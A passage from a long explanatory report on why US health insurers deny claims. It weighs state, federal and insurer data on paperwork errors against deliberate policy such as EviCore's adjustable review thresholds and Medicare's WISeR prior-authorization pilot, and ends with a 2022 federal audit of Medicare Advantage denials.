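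Telling a hospital's error from an insurer's requires a record of what the hospital sent and when, plus the text of the rule in force at the time. A payment notice contains neither. KFF suggests that regulators count coding errors separately from requests for information the provider had already supplied, which would at least separate the hospital's errors from some of the insurer's.

If a documentation error is any missing, wrong or late item, whoever caused it, then the term covers both notes the hospital never sent and notes the insurer misplaced. It doesn't cover an insurer's request for notes the plan's rules didn't require, because the file was already complete. A tally of reason codes would still put all three cases in the same category. If the claim was otherwise in order, the denial was wrongful when the insurer misplaced the notes or asked for notes the plan didn't require.

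Patients make mistakes too. According to UnitedHealthcare's *Get the facts*, the insurer most often holds a claim for further review because the patient may not be a member, typically because someone changed plans and didn't show the provider the new card. X12 has separate codes for information that the patient (227) or another provider (148) failed to supply.

### A missing modifier

A modifier is a two-character suffix on a procedure code. Modifier 25, for example, means that a doctor did a separate examination on the same day as a minor procedure.

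Say a patient sees a dermatologist about a rash, and the doctor also freezes off a wart. The price of removing a wart includes a quick look at it, so the insurer pays for an office visit as well only if the doctor did substantially more. This doctor did, and the notes describe the rash. But the clinic's billing clerk enters the visit and the wart removal without modifier 25.

The insurer's system finds an office visit and a minor procedure, a wart removal, on the same date with no modifier. Under a claim edit, the system pays for the wart removal and denies the visit. The notice might carry code 236, meaning that two procedures on the same day are incompatible under the National Correct Coding Initiative, a federal set of billing edits, or code 97, meaning that the payment for another service already covers this one. The clerk adds the modifier and resubmits the claim, and the insurer pays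 for the visit.

No human at the insurer took part, so in that sense the denial was fully automated. It also resulted from a documentation error by the clinic. A study that sorted denials into "software" and "paperwork" would have to put this one in both groups or choose between them arbitrarily. But the software probably didn't change the outcome, because an examiner applying the same rule by hand would also have denied the claim.

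The edit would have produced the same denial if the doctor had looked only at the wart. In that case the clinic shouldn't have billed for a visit, and adding the modifier would get it money it wasn't owed. As with PxDx, the codes alone don't show whether the doctor did more than look at the wart. Payment on resubmission doesn't show this either, unless someone checks the doctor's notes.

### Reasons in the marketplace data

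KFF's analysis of plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, contains the most widely cited breakdown of reasons for denials. In 2024, insurers denied 19 percent of 451 million in-network claims, with individual insurers' rates ranging from 3 to 36 percent. They denied an average of 37 percent of the 44 million out-of-network claims.

The most common stated reason for in-network denials was "other", at 36 percent. Administrative reasons made up 25 percent, excluded services 13 percent, missing authorization or referral 9 percent, and lack of medical necessity 5 percent. Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024* adds that 7 percent were for patients the plan did not cover.

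The administrative category is broader than documentation errors. It includes duplicates and claims from unapproved providers as well as missing information and late filing. If many of these denials were for duplicates of claims the insurer had already paid, documentation errors that cost anyone money could account for well under 25 percent of denials. If everything under "other" were administrative, the administrative share would be 61 percent. The federal data can't narrow that range, so they don't show whether paperwork problems cause most denials.

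The percentages are also shares of reasons, not of claims. Insurers reported about 79 million reasons, which cover any claim denied at some point, including those later paid. In the end, the same plans denied about 66 million claims. In KFF's example, the claim with the misspelled name would add two reasons to the tally, although the lack of coverage alone was enough to deny it.

Insurers report denial reasons only for plans they still offer two years later. For 2024 that was 2,514 of 4,415 plans, or 57 percent. KFF excluded out-of-network denials from the breakdown because they may depend more on the type of plan than on how the insurer processes claims.

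Some insurers' reasons for denying claims are so lopsided that reporting habits or plan rules probably explain them better than the quality of the paperwork. Missing authorization or referral made up 97 percent of denial reasons at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona. At Molina Healthcare of Mississippi, medical necessity made up 38 percent, more than seven times the national share.

The federal file doesn't record whether software or a person made each decision, so nobody can use it to count the denials that were both administrative and automated.

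Consumers appealed at least 262,982 in-network denials, about 0.3 percent of the total, and KFF reports that insurers upheld 66 percent of the denials appealed. (The published count of upheld denials, 165,863, is only 63 percent of the appeals, possibly because counts for some insurers are missing or suppressed.) With so few appeals, the reasons insurers give usually go unchallenged, at least by patients.

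### Reasons in state data

Connecticut requires its larger health insurers to report why they deny claims. Vermont requires separate figures for mental health, substance use treatment and prescription drugs. KFF puts the overall denial rate for 2024 at 14 percent for the largest insurers in Connecticut and 8.5 percent in Vermont, but does not break down either rate by reason. These rates are not directly comparable with the marketplace's 19 percent, because both states' figures include group plans and do not separate in-network from out-of-network claims. The lower rates are weak evidence that providers in those states make fewer errors or that insurers there are more generous.

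Massachusetts has published much more detail. Its regulators told insurers how to assign every reason code to one of 11 categories, which limits the use of a vague "other" category. The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission's *Evidence of Administrative Complexity* (2026) analyzes 45.9 million claim lines (individual billed services) from 2024, of which insurers denied 20.4 percent. The right-hand column below converts the commission's figures into shares of the denials.

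| Stated reason | Share of all lines | Share of denied lines |
|---|---|---|
| Other administrative | 11.7% | 57% |
| Incomplete claim or coding error | 3.0% | 15% |
| Patient, provider or service not covered | 2.7% | 13% |
| Duplicate claim or coverage | 1.9% | 9% |
| No authorization or referral | 0.6% | 3% |
| Not medically necessary, or experimental | 0.5% | 2% |

Administrative reasons, including duplicates, account for 81 percent of the denials, and clinical reasons for very few. The share of all lines denied for administrative reasons rose only slightly, from 15.8 percent in 2022 to 16.6 percent in 2024. The commission writes that clinical reasons made up at most 1 percent of *denials* at any insurer. That can't be right if they made up more than 2 percent overall, so it presumably means 1 percent of claims.

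This is the best public evidence that most denials are administrative, but it is weaker evidence that providers make most of the mistakes. Only 15 percent of denied lines fall under incomplete claims and coding errors. The much larger "other administrative" category covers failures to meet an insurer's rules and procedures, including filing deadlines, documentation requirements and rules about which services to bill separately. The commission describes administrative denials as largely due to errors in submission, but it worked from codes rather than claim files, so it couldn't check who had made an error.

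The categories probably don't measure only provider mistakes, because they differ so much between Massachusetts insurers. Among denied bills for doctors' medical and surgical services, almost 80 percent at Fallon were for incomplete claims or coding errors. At United Healthcare and at MGBHP, another insurer in the state, about 90 percent were "other administrative". Doctors are unlikely to make such different mistakes depending on which insurer they bill. It is more likely that the insurers have different rules or choose different denial codes for the same problem. The commission also notes that each insurer has its own submission technology and documentation requirements, and thinks this may cause many of the denials.

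The data are also limited to plans in which the insurer bears the cost, and they leave out inpatient claims, pharmacy claims and everything from Cigna, whose data had quality problems. A claim that an insurer denies and later pays appears as one denied claim and one paid claim, with no link between them. Administrative denials may be especially likely to lead to resubmission, and each failed attempt adds another denial to the count.

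### Insurers' figures on paperwork

AHIP, as quoted by Word & Brown, responded to the marketplace data by saying that the "vast majority" of denials are for one of four reasons: incorrect or incomplete submissions from providers, duplicates, unproven or unsafe treatments, and services that the plan doesn't cover. Only the first two concern the submission. The other two are decisions about what to cover, so the statement doesn't mean that most denials are paperwork problems, though people often read it that way. The list includes nearly every reason for denial except missing authorization and disputes over whether a patient needed a proven treatment.

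AHIP gave no figures with the statement. The Massachusetts data support it well as a description of stated reasons, since administrative denials alone make up 81 percent. In the marketplace data, administrative reasons and excluded services together make up only 38 percent, and another 36 percent are unexplained. Neither source supports the words "from providers".

UnitedHealth's figure of 85 percent comes from Andrew Witty, then the company's chief executive, answering an analyst's question about customer satisfaction on January 16, 2025. In the transcript published by Fortune (2025), Witty says that most claims that get "held up" went to the wrong company, lacked the right information or were for patients without the right benefits. In his view, probably 85 percent or more of the claims that go to the wrong place and come back for resubmission could be avoided with real-time processing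 and a standard way of submitting claims. HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, took the 85 percent to apply only to claims sent to the wrong health plan, but Witty's wording is ambiguous and he might have meant all the held-up claims. Either way, he was giving an opinion about what better technology could prevent, and he did not say that 85 percent of denials are providers' mistakes.

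The company had published a more useful estimate a month earlier. According to UnitedHealth Group (2024), its insurance arm pays about 90 percent of medical claims on submission, and about half of those it doesn't pay initially have correctable administrative errors, such as missing documentation. Most of the other unpaid claims are duplicates or are for people it doesn't insure.

The company has given two different figures for clinical denials. The December statement puts them at about 0.5 percent of the claims that need further review, which would be about 0.05 percent of all claims. Witty said that clinical reasons account for less than 0.5 percent of *all* claims, and UnitedHealthcare also uses all claims as the base. That figure is up to ten times as high and would make clinical denials up to 5 percent of the claims that the company doesn't pay at first.

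UnitedHealthcare advertises an approval rate of 98 percent, but only for claims that are complete, on time, not duplicates and for eligible members. This rate excludes paperwork denials, so it doesn't show how common they are. In Massachusetts, where the state counted every line of each claim, United denied 28 percent, the highest rate of the nine insurers shown. Counting lines can exaggerate the problem. In an example from the company, reported in Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth Group, two Blues plans had highest denial rates*, the insurer pays the fee for giving a routine vaccination, but the claim may still appear as denied because it also lists the vaccine itself, for which no payment is due.

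At least one insurer attributes far less than half of its denials to paperwork. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama told the Star Tribune that filing errors accounted for "more than 20%" of its denials in 2023. It denied 35 percent of in-network marketplace claims that year, according to KFF. If the 20 percent figure applies to those claims, the insurer denied about 7 percent of them for filing errors and another 28 percent for other reasons.

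The figure of 77 percent for "paperwork errors and plan design" comes from *ACA Insurers Still Reject 1 in 5 Claims*, an analysis by the personal finance website MoneyGeek. MoneyGeek added 40 percent for administrative reasons, 25 percent for coverage or eligibility and 12 percent for missing authorization or referral. Only the 40 percent is paperwork in the usual sense. A hospital can submit a flawless claim and still not get paid if the plan excludes the service.

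MoneyGeek also writes that medical necessity was the basis for "fewer than one in four" denials, which is true but misleading because the remaining 23 percent consists of 9 percent for medical necessity and 14 percent for "other".

MoneyGeek and KFF used the same federal file for 2024, yet their shares differ:

| Stated reason | KFF | MoneyGeek |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | 25% | 40% |
| Other | 36% | 14% |
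| Coverage or eligibility | At least 20% | 25% |
| No authorization or referral | 9% | 12% |
| Medical necessity | 5% | 9% |

MoneyGeek explains how it calculated denial rates but not how it calculated the share of denials for each reason. Other parts of its analysis also call for caution. MoneyGeek counts 46 million in-network claims, about a tenth of KFF's total, yet reports the same denial rate. It says in one place that policyholders won 56 percent of their appeals and in another that insurers *upheld* 56 percent of them. Using KFF's shares, MoneyGeek's method would give 54 to 59 percent instead of 77, depending on how much of the unlisted remainder is about coverage limits.

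### How many denials are correctable

Optum (2024), a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, analyzed about 124 million payment notices from more than 1,400 hospitals and classified 84 percent of denials in 2023 as "potentially avoidable". This is close to Witty's 85 percent, though he didn't cite the analysis. Optum attributed 24 percent of denials to registration and eligibility problems, such as out-of-date insurance details.

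In an earlier edition, Change Healthcare (2020), which Optum's parent later bought, classified 34 percent of denials as avoidable, 52 percent as potentially avoidable and 14 percent as unavoidable. Adding the first two gives 86 percent, but most of that total is denials the company considered only potentially avoidable. In October 2025, Optum (2025) dropped the qualification, writing in a product announcement that 84 percent of first-time denials "are avoidable".

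A denial can be avoidable even if the claim contains no error. For example, a hospital can avoid a denial for missing authorization by requesting authorization, even if it believes the plan had no right to require it. Avoidable denials can also be hard to reverse. Optum estimated that hospitals could not recover payment for 22 percent of avoidable denials, or about 18 percent of all denials.

Surveys of providers are less informative about the share of denials caused by documentation errors. In a 2025 survey by Experian Health, which sells billing software, 41 percent of providers reported that insurers denied at least 10 percent of their claims. That figure is a share of providers, so it can't be converted into a share of denials that better data would prevent. AJMC's *AI Seen as Key to Reducing Health Care Claim Denials, Survey Finds* (2025) lists inaccurate data, staff shortages and outdated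 technology among the causes of rising denials. Providers acknowledge errors on their own side even though they have an interest in blaming insurers.

Insurers eventually pay many of the claims they first deny, but this doesn't show how many involved a provider's error, because an insurer also pays when it finds notes it had overlooked.

A more direct test would be to correct errors before submission and see how much denials fall. Kim and colleagues built a tool that could be used this way, a neural network trained on 2.9 million past claims to predict whether an insurer would deny a claim, with which reason codes and how soon. It also flags suspicious fields by calculating how much a small change in each would affect the predicted chance of denial, so a clerk could check those fields first.

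At one health system, the model caught 22 percent more denials than the best alternative the researchers tried, when set so that 95 percent of its warnings were correct. They did not measure whether using it reduced denials. A model can also predict denials that no change to the paperwork would prevent. If a plan never covers a certain procedure, for example, a model can learn to predict those denials almost perfectly.

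*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing what would have prevented a denial. The system it describes can change a detail of a claim, such as whether it has an approved authorization, and recalculate the predicted risk of denial. But the study used synthetic claims and policies from fictional insurers, so its results can't show how many real denials are correctable.

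Companies have tried similar checks on real patients. One product, Optum Real, lets a provider check coverage and find known problems with a claim when submitting it. Allina Health, a hospital group in Minnesota and Wisconsin, tested it in outpatient radiology and cardiology. In its announcement, Optum reports fewer administrative errors across more than 5,000 visits but gives no denial rate from before or after the test.

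PYMNTS's *UnitedHealth Spends $1.5 Billion on AI and Wants Double Back* reports a figure from a UnitedHealth earnings call that a tool that checks prescriptions in advance reduced denials for missing information by 68 percent. If that figure is accurate, most of these denials were preventable. The tool's effect on all denials depends on how many are for missing information. In Massachusetts, incomplete claims and coding errors made up 15 percent of denied lines, so a tool that worked equally well on all of those would prevent about one denial in ten.

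## When a denial is deliberate policy

Better paperwork can't prevent a denial when the insurer has decided not to pay for the service. People call such denials deliberate policy, which can mean at least four things, each requiring different evidence to prove: a written exclusion, a clinical criterion stricter than the program allows, a review threshold or target chosen for its savings, or a known error that nobody fixes.

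### What would prove intent

A denial is easiest to prove deliberate when it rests on a written exclusion. If a plan excludes hearing aids, the insurer will deny every claim for them, and the contract is enough to prove that whoever wrote the plan intended this. Excluded services made up 13 percent of the stated reasons for denials in the marketplace data, more than medical necessity did. People can still dispute whether an exclusion is legal or applies to a patient's case.

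Intent is harder to prove when an insurer's clinical criteria are stricter than the program's rules. Since 2024, according to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow the same criteria as traditional Medicare, and they can't use prior authorization to make coverage more restrictive. Comparing an insurer's guideline with Medicare's can show that the insurer's is stricter, as auditors have sometimes found, but not why. In 2018 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, audited an insurer that used EviCore to review requests. The audit, which ProPublica obtained, linked EviCore to "inappropriate denials" for 30 patients because the company had not kept its cancer guidelines up to date. That could be simple neglect, and proving intent would take something like a memo showing that the company knew about the newer standard but kept the old one because it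 was cheaper.

An insurer can also keep its criteria the same but change how many requests its staff examine, or give the staff a target. For example, NaviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, had a target for patients' length of stay. The best evidence of a deliberate policy is a contract that pays for savings, a forecast of savings made before the change, or a record of settings changed after a cost review. A Senate investigation obtained internal documents of this kind from large Medicare Advantage insurers. Cigna's presentation on the nerve test is such a forecast. ProPublica also reports that some Cigna executives doubted whether such fast denials were legal, and that the company's lawyers approved the idea. So Cigna adopted PxDx after some deliberation, though this doesn't prove that anyone there thought the denials were wrong.

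The most important facts about a known error are when the insurer learned of it and how long the denials continued afterward. Carelon, EviCore's largest competitor, paid $13 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit that accused it of setting its fax machines to receive only 5 to 10 pages, then denying longer requests for lack of documentation. Carelon denied the allegations and admitted no fault. If the allegations were true, the denials would have been coded as a problem with the doctor's paperwork when the company had caused it. The page limit could still have started as an ordinary machine setting. Stronger evidence of intent would be complaints from doctors that reached a manager who left the limit in place.

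### EviCore's adjustable threshold

EviCore, which Cigna owns, reviews requests on behalf of insurers that cover about 100 million people. Its software scores each request using data from the doctor's office. Five former employees told ProPublica that the score estimates the chance of approval, and that EviCore can choose the score below which a request goes to its nurses and doctors. The software approves the rest. Only a doctor can issue a final denial.

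Suppose 1,000 requests have accurate scores between 75 and 95 percent, with an average of 85. With the threshold at 75, the software approves them all. Raising the threshold to 95 sends them all to reviewers, who refuse about 150. A doctor signs each denial, using the same guidelines as before, and every denial may be correct. But the software would have approved those 150 requests at the lower threshold, and no patient's file would show that someone had raised it.

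Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that the company uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care and reduce the administrative burden on providers". EviCore also said that it bases decisions solely on its guidelines and doesn't interpret them differently for different clients. Even if all of this is true, one client's members could get many more denials than another's, because the threshold determines which requests anyone compares with the guidelines. Cigna also said that the teams who develop the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers. That may protect reviewers from sales pressure, but it doesn't rule out this difference either, because the threshold takes effect before a reviewer sees the request.

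The evidence about motive is fairly strong, though it comes mostly from anonymous former employees. Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate for reviews. Under other agreements, called risk contracts, EviCore takes on the cost of a type of care. If an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore holds the cost below that, EviCore keeps the difference or splits it with the insurer. EviCore promises clients $3 in savings for every $1 they spend on it, and its salespeople have boasted of a 15 percent increase in denials. A former employee said Aetna and Cigna asked for "high touch" plans, which send more cases to review. Aetna did not directly say whether it used them. It said it never automates medical necessity denials, which is compatible with using them. Cigna did not answer questions about the plans.

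Former employees also said that when EviCore wasn't saving its clients enough to justify its contracts, it sometimes adjusted the software without telling them. In that case the denials followed a deliberate policy of the contractor's, which the insurer may not have known about.

A company can also have innocent reasons to move a threshold. Any tool that approves some requests automatically needs one, and with a low threshold it approves care that the guidelines would not support. EviCore also adjusts its software to approve more requests when doctors or employers complain about high rejection rates. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that raising or lowering the number of manual reviews didn't appear to break any standard. He was more troubled by payment for reducing claims, which he thought might prevent the objective evaluation that the law requires.

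ProPublica's comparison of denial rates is weaker evidence. EviCore refused almost 20 percent of requests in Arkansas in whole or in part, while Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 7 percent in 2022. But EviCore specializes in expensive procedures, and Medicare Advantage insurers review all kinds of care. EviCore said it most often denies requests because the doctor left out necessary information. A higher threshold could also increase those denials if requests with missing information tend to score lower.

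A single case rarely shows whether a denial was deliberate policy. In late 2021 EviCore twice refused a heart catheterization for Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old welder in Ohio with shortness of breath and swollen feet. It later approved a stress test, which costs about $315, compared with $3,500 for a catheterization. Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after the test. Of four cardiology experts who reviewed the case for ProPublica, three thought the catheterization was appropriate and one would have started with the stress test. They disagreed about whether the guideline suited this patient. Finding out whether the threshold affected the refusals would require Cupp's score and EviCore's settings on the day of each request.

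### WISeR: paying reviewers from savings

Traditional Medicare began an experiment with a similar division of labor on January 1, 2026. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, adds prior authorization in six states, and CMS plans to run it through 2031. A different technology company handles each state. WEDI (2025), a health data industry group, lists Cohere Health for Texas, Genzeon for New Jersey, Humata Health for Oklahoma, Innovaccer for Ohio, Virtix Health for Washington and Zyter for Arizona.

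WISeR covers 13 services by the usual count, including epidural steroid injections for pain, several kinds of implanted nerve stimulator, fusion of the neck vertebrae, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS explains in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) that it looked for services that already had public coverage criteria, were generally not emergencies, and cost more than the review. It also considered which approvals would be easy to automate.

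A doctor who plans one of these treatments can ask the company to approve it first. If the doctor doesn't, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Software can approve a request on its own, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The doctor can also go ahead with the treatment and submit a claim. Medicare's regular contractor then denies the claim, and the doctor can appeal.

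According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, regular Medicare contractors receive what it costs them to review claims, whereas WISeR companies earn a share of the spending they avert. To calculate that share, CMS multiplies the number of refused requests that never lead to a paid claim by the average past payment for the service in that region. It then subtracts the share of claims that Medicare would have denied anyway, applies the company's percentage, and adjusts the result for accuracy and speed.

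For example, suppose a company refuses 100 requests for a treatment that costs $1,000 on average, and doctors later win approval for 30 of them. The other 70 count as $70,000 of averted spending. If Medicare used to deny 3 percent of these claims, the total falls to $67,900. If the company's share is 10 percent, it earns $6,790.

The company earns as much from a wrong refusal as from a correct one if the doctor gives up. CMS takes back the payment if an appeal succeeds, but doctors and patients appealed only 6.4 percent of refused requests in traditional Medicare in 2022, according to KFF. Resubmitting the request may be a better safeguard because it is simpler than appealing and, as the National Law Review points out, the company pays to process each new attempt.

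CMS rejects the idea that this encourages refusals. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS says companies have an incentive to decide correctly the first time because the agency will monitor denials, cut payments for deficiencies and remove companies if necessary. CMS also says that WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers.

How well this works depends on the size of the penalties. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) analyzes about 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. According to EFF, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. In the example above, a 10 percent penalty would cost the company $679, and it could make up for that with eight more refusals that were not overturned. Withholding all payment or removing the company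 from the program would be a much stronger deterrent, if CMS used those powers.

### The WISeR records and results

EFF published a further batch of records in October 2026, including letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters and the companies' replies for Newsweek:

| Company | CMS's complaint | Company's written reply |
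|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases had no decision letter, some after 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
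| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal missed an extended deadline | None in the release |

Three of the four complaints concern delays and missing systems. These could harm patients, but they look more like poor preparation than an effort to refuse care, and the payment formula pays a company nothing for a late answer. The exception is the complaint about Virtix. According to EFF, in the program's first three months Virtix refused more requests than it approved, and Virtix and one other company together refused over 20,000. On its *WISeR Model* page, Virtix Health promises that technology alone never declines a request. CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan, but *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), by the law firm Parker Poe, attributes the order to the company missing the 72-hour deadline for decisions.

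Innovaccer's records are hard to explain by profit alone. Although the company earns money only from refusals, it told CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. Innovaccer and Virtix worked under the same payment formula, so the formula alone can't explain why they behaved so differently.

The best evidence so far on WISeR's results comes from a study described in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The researchers used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country from 2024 to mid-2026. In the pilot's first six months, patients in those states received epidural steroid injections 15 percent less often than expected, and the other services studied nearly 20 percent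 less often. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

The study doesn't separate treatments that a company refused from those that were delayed or that doctors stopped requesting. The gap may have narrowed because the companies gradually cleared a backlog or, as researcher Michael Barnett suggested, because doctors are adapting to the system. The lead author, Hannah Neprash, said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

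Delays alone were a serious burden in some places. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals that Hanson cites, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Tahir describes an Oklahoma rancher who drove a total of 10 hours over two trips for one epidural because he learned on the first trip that he needed approval. A denial rate would not include either burden.

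WISeR is deliberate policy in the sense that CMS openly set out to reduce the use of these services, but that doesn't mean CMS intended the companies to refuse care that Medicare covers. Outsiders can examine much of the evidence on this point. EFF's index of the records includes the companies' agreements, the government actuaries' estimates of the program's impact, and the internal investment plan. With a private insurer, documents like these usually become public only through a lawsuit, an investigation or a leak.

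Under the investment plan, the program could also add more urgent services in later years, such as air ambulances and cancer treatment. But the program may not last that long, because the temporary law that funds it expires on December 11, 2026, and a House committee has already voted to cut off its money.

### The argument from profit

Critics of insurers often infer intent from a rise in denials. Written out in full, the argument has a premise that people tend to leave unstated:

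1. The insurer makes more money when it denies more.
2. Its denials rose.
3. Nothing else adequately explains the rise.
4. Therefore the insurer intended it.

Premise 1 depends on who pays for the care. An insurer that bears the cost keeps the money it doesn't pay out, minus the cost of reviews and appeals. When an employer bears the cost, the immediate savings go to the employer, though the insurer may still need to show savings to keep the contract. EviCore gains directly from denials under a risk contract but not under a flat rate. Denial rates can also be high when the reviewer has nothing to gain. Traditional Medicare's refusal rate was about 23 percent in 2024, though the contractors that made the decisions were paid only their costs. A high rate therefore isn't enough to infer a profit motive, although this one covers too few services to show that profit is irrelevant.

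Medicare Advantage insurers refused 7.4 percent of requests in 2022, 6.4 percent in 2023 and 7.7 percent in 2024. The 2024 rate was clearly higher than in 2023 but only slightly higher than in 2022. Refusals grew by roughly 900,000 between 2023 and 2024, and about 200,000 of those would have occurred even at the 2023 rate because insurers received more requests.

Comparing insurers raises a similar problem. UnitedHealth refused 12.8 percent of requests in 2024 and Elevance only 4.2 percent, but UnitedHealth required far fewer requests. Multiplying KFF's figures for requests per member by the refusal rates gives a different picture:

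| Insurer | Requests per member | Share refused | Refusals per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

Three insurers whose refusal rates differ by a factor of three refused about the same number of requests per member. That doesn't mean they are equally strict, because their members' health and the services they review differ. If an insurer stops reviewing services it nearly always approves, its refusal rate rises even if it refuses no more requests than before. UnitedHealth has cut the number of services that need approval and exempted some providers, which may account for part of its high rate.

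Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument, because denials could rise without anyone at the insurer wanting more of them. Providers may bill for more services or use more expensive codes, perhaps with help from AI billing tools, and an insurer applying unchanged rules would then deny more claims. People may also use more care, or an insurer may gain members. Medicare Advantage grew from 22 million people in 2019 to 33 million in 2024 while requests per member stayed at about 1.7, so the number of refusals would have grown by half even if insurers had refused the same share of requests.

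Denials can also result from a rule change. WISeR produced thousands of refusals in its first months because Medicare had not previously required approval for the services it reviews. An insurer might also fail to notice that a contractor has raised a threshold or is using an outdated guideline. The insurer would still be responsible, but for negligence rather than a deliberate policy.

None of these explanations rules out intent, and a rise can have several causes at once. A pattern that the other explanations don't predict would support an inference of intent. For instance, if EviCore's denials rose for clients with risk contracts but not for similar clients paying a flat rate, more billing and higher use of care would be poor explanations. A jump just after a disappointing savings report would also suggest intent, especially if the mix of requests had stayed the same.

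Even a sound version of the argument would prove only that the insurer wanted to deny more claims, not that the denials were wrong. The insurer might have been trying to stop paying for care that didn't help anyone.

### The case for utilization review

Insurers and CMS both argue that a lot of care is unnecessary or of little value. CMS cites estimates that waste makes up about 25 percent of US health spending, and that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Doctors who bill for each service earn more by providing more, so they have a profit motive too, as critics say insurers do. Unnecessary treatment can also injure people. A 2019 study that CMS cites linked treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

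There is good evidence that prior authorization reduces spending. Medicare's half-yearly spending on five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023, and CMS thinks prior authorization contributed. But both supporters and critics of prior authorization would predict this fall, because spending would drop even if review deterred doctors from requesting useful care along with useless care.

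In 2019 EviCore, which worked for Vermont's Medicaid program, reported that requests for cardiology scans there had fallen by 38 percent in a little over a year. EviCore calls this a "sentinel effect", in which doctors order fewer inappropriate scans because they know someone is checking. Doctors told ProPublica that people stop making legitimate requests because the process is exhausting. Either explanation would fit the drop in requests. Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?* cites a Commonwealth Fund survey in which 41 percent of those refused prior authorization reported delays in their care, and over a quarter thought their health had got worse as a result. These are patients' own judgments, but they are a reason not to assume that prior authorization prevents only unnecessary care.

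The strongest case for review comes from Medicare's earlier program for repeated, non-emergency ambulance trips, such as rides to dialysis. It saved about $650 million over four years. The Federal Register (2025) notice for WISeR reports that evaluators found no adverse effect on quality or access, as measured by emergency visits, hospitalizations and deaths. That result may not carry over to WISeR, because many patients have a cheap substitute for an ambulance ride, but there may not be one for a nerve stimulator. CMS says it may track whether refusals lead to more surgery or new prescriptions for pain medication. As of June 2026, it had released no comprehensive data on WISeR, according to a letter from House members published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026).

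## What audits of denied files have found

Having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of denied claims is a better test than relying on reason codes, which give the insurer's own account, or appeals, which cover only contested denials. The sample also includes bills that a clinic wrote off without appealing. Reviewers can compare each file with the rule the insurer cited, decide whether the denial was right and, if it wasn't, work out what went wrong.

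Audits of denied files are slow and expensive, so the samples tend to be small. Reviewers also depend on the insurer to hand over the whole file, and physicians can disagree about the same patient. The most thorough public audit covers a single week of 2019.

### The 2022 audit of Medicare Advantage

In April 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, an audit of 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which had nearly 80 percent of the program's members. Each insurer listed the denials it had issued from June 1 to June 7, 2019, for a total of 282,830. The inspectors grouped these by type and by how many the insurer had issued, then randomly selected 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials.

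Seventy of the 500 sampled denials were not real refusals, and 67 of those were payment denials. Some were exact duplicates of other claims. Others recorded visits the insurer had already covered through a fixed payment per patient, or were bills a provider sent only to get a denial to show a second insurer. The inspectors excluded all 70. Projected to the full list, the exclusions remove about 110,000 of 270,000 payment denials, so counting every denial would have overstated real refusals to pay by more than two-thirds.

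Coding and billing specialists reviewed the remaining 430 files. In 268, the dispute was purely administrative, for example over whether the claim had arrived on time. The other 162 also went to a physician. If the physician thought the service was unnecessary, the inspectors accepted the denial as correct. If the physician thought it was necessary, a panel of three had to agree, and a coding specialist then had to confirm that the request met Medicare's rules. Because a finding against the insurer required more agreement than a finding in its favor, the estimates of wrongful denials may be a little low.

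| | Refused authorizations | Refused payments |
|---|---|---|
| Real refusals in the week | 12,273 | 160,378 |
| Share that met the rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 8.9–19.3% | 11.7–26.8% |
| Wrongful denials in the week | 1,631 | 28,949 |
| Of these, reversed within three months | 343 | 10,140 |

For authorizations, "the rules" means Medicare's coverage rules; for payments, it also includes the insurer's billing rules. If every week of 2019 had been like this one, the 15 insurers would have wrongly refused about 85,000 authorizations and 1.5 million payments.

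The last row shows how much a study of appeals would have missed. By the time the inspectors asked for the files, insurers had reversed about a fifth of the wrongful authorization refusals and a third of the wrongful payment denials. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrongful authorization refusal that was appealed, so nobody had appealed the rest. Of the 26 wrongful payment denials in the sample, insurers reversed 12 only after the inspectors requested the file.

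### Software errors and human errors

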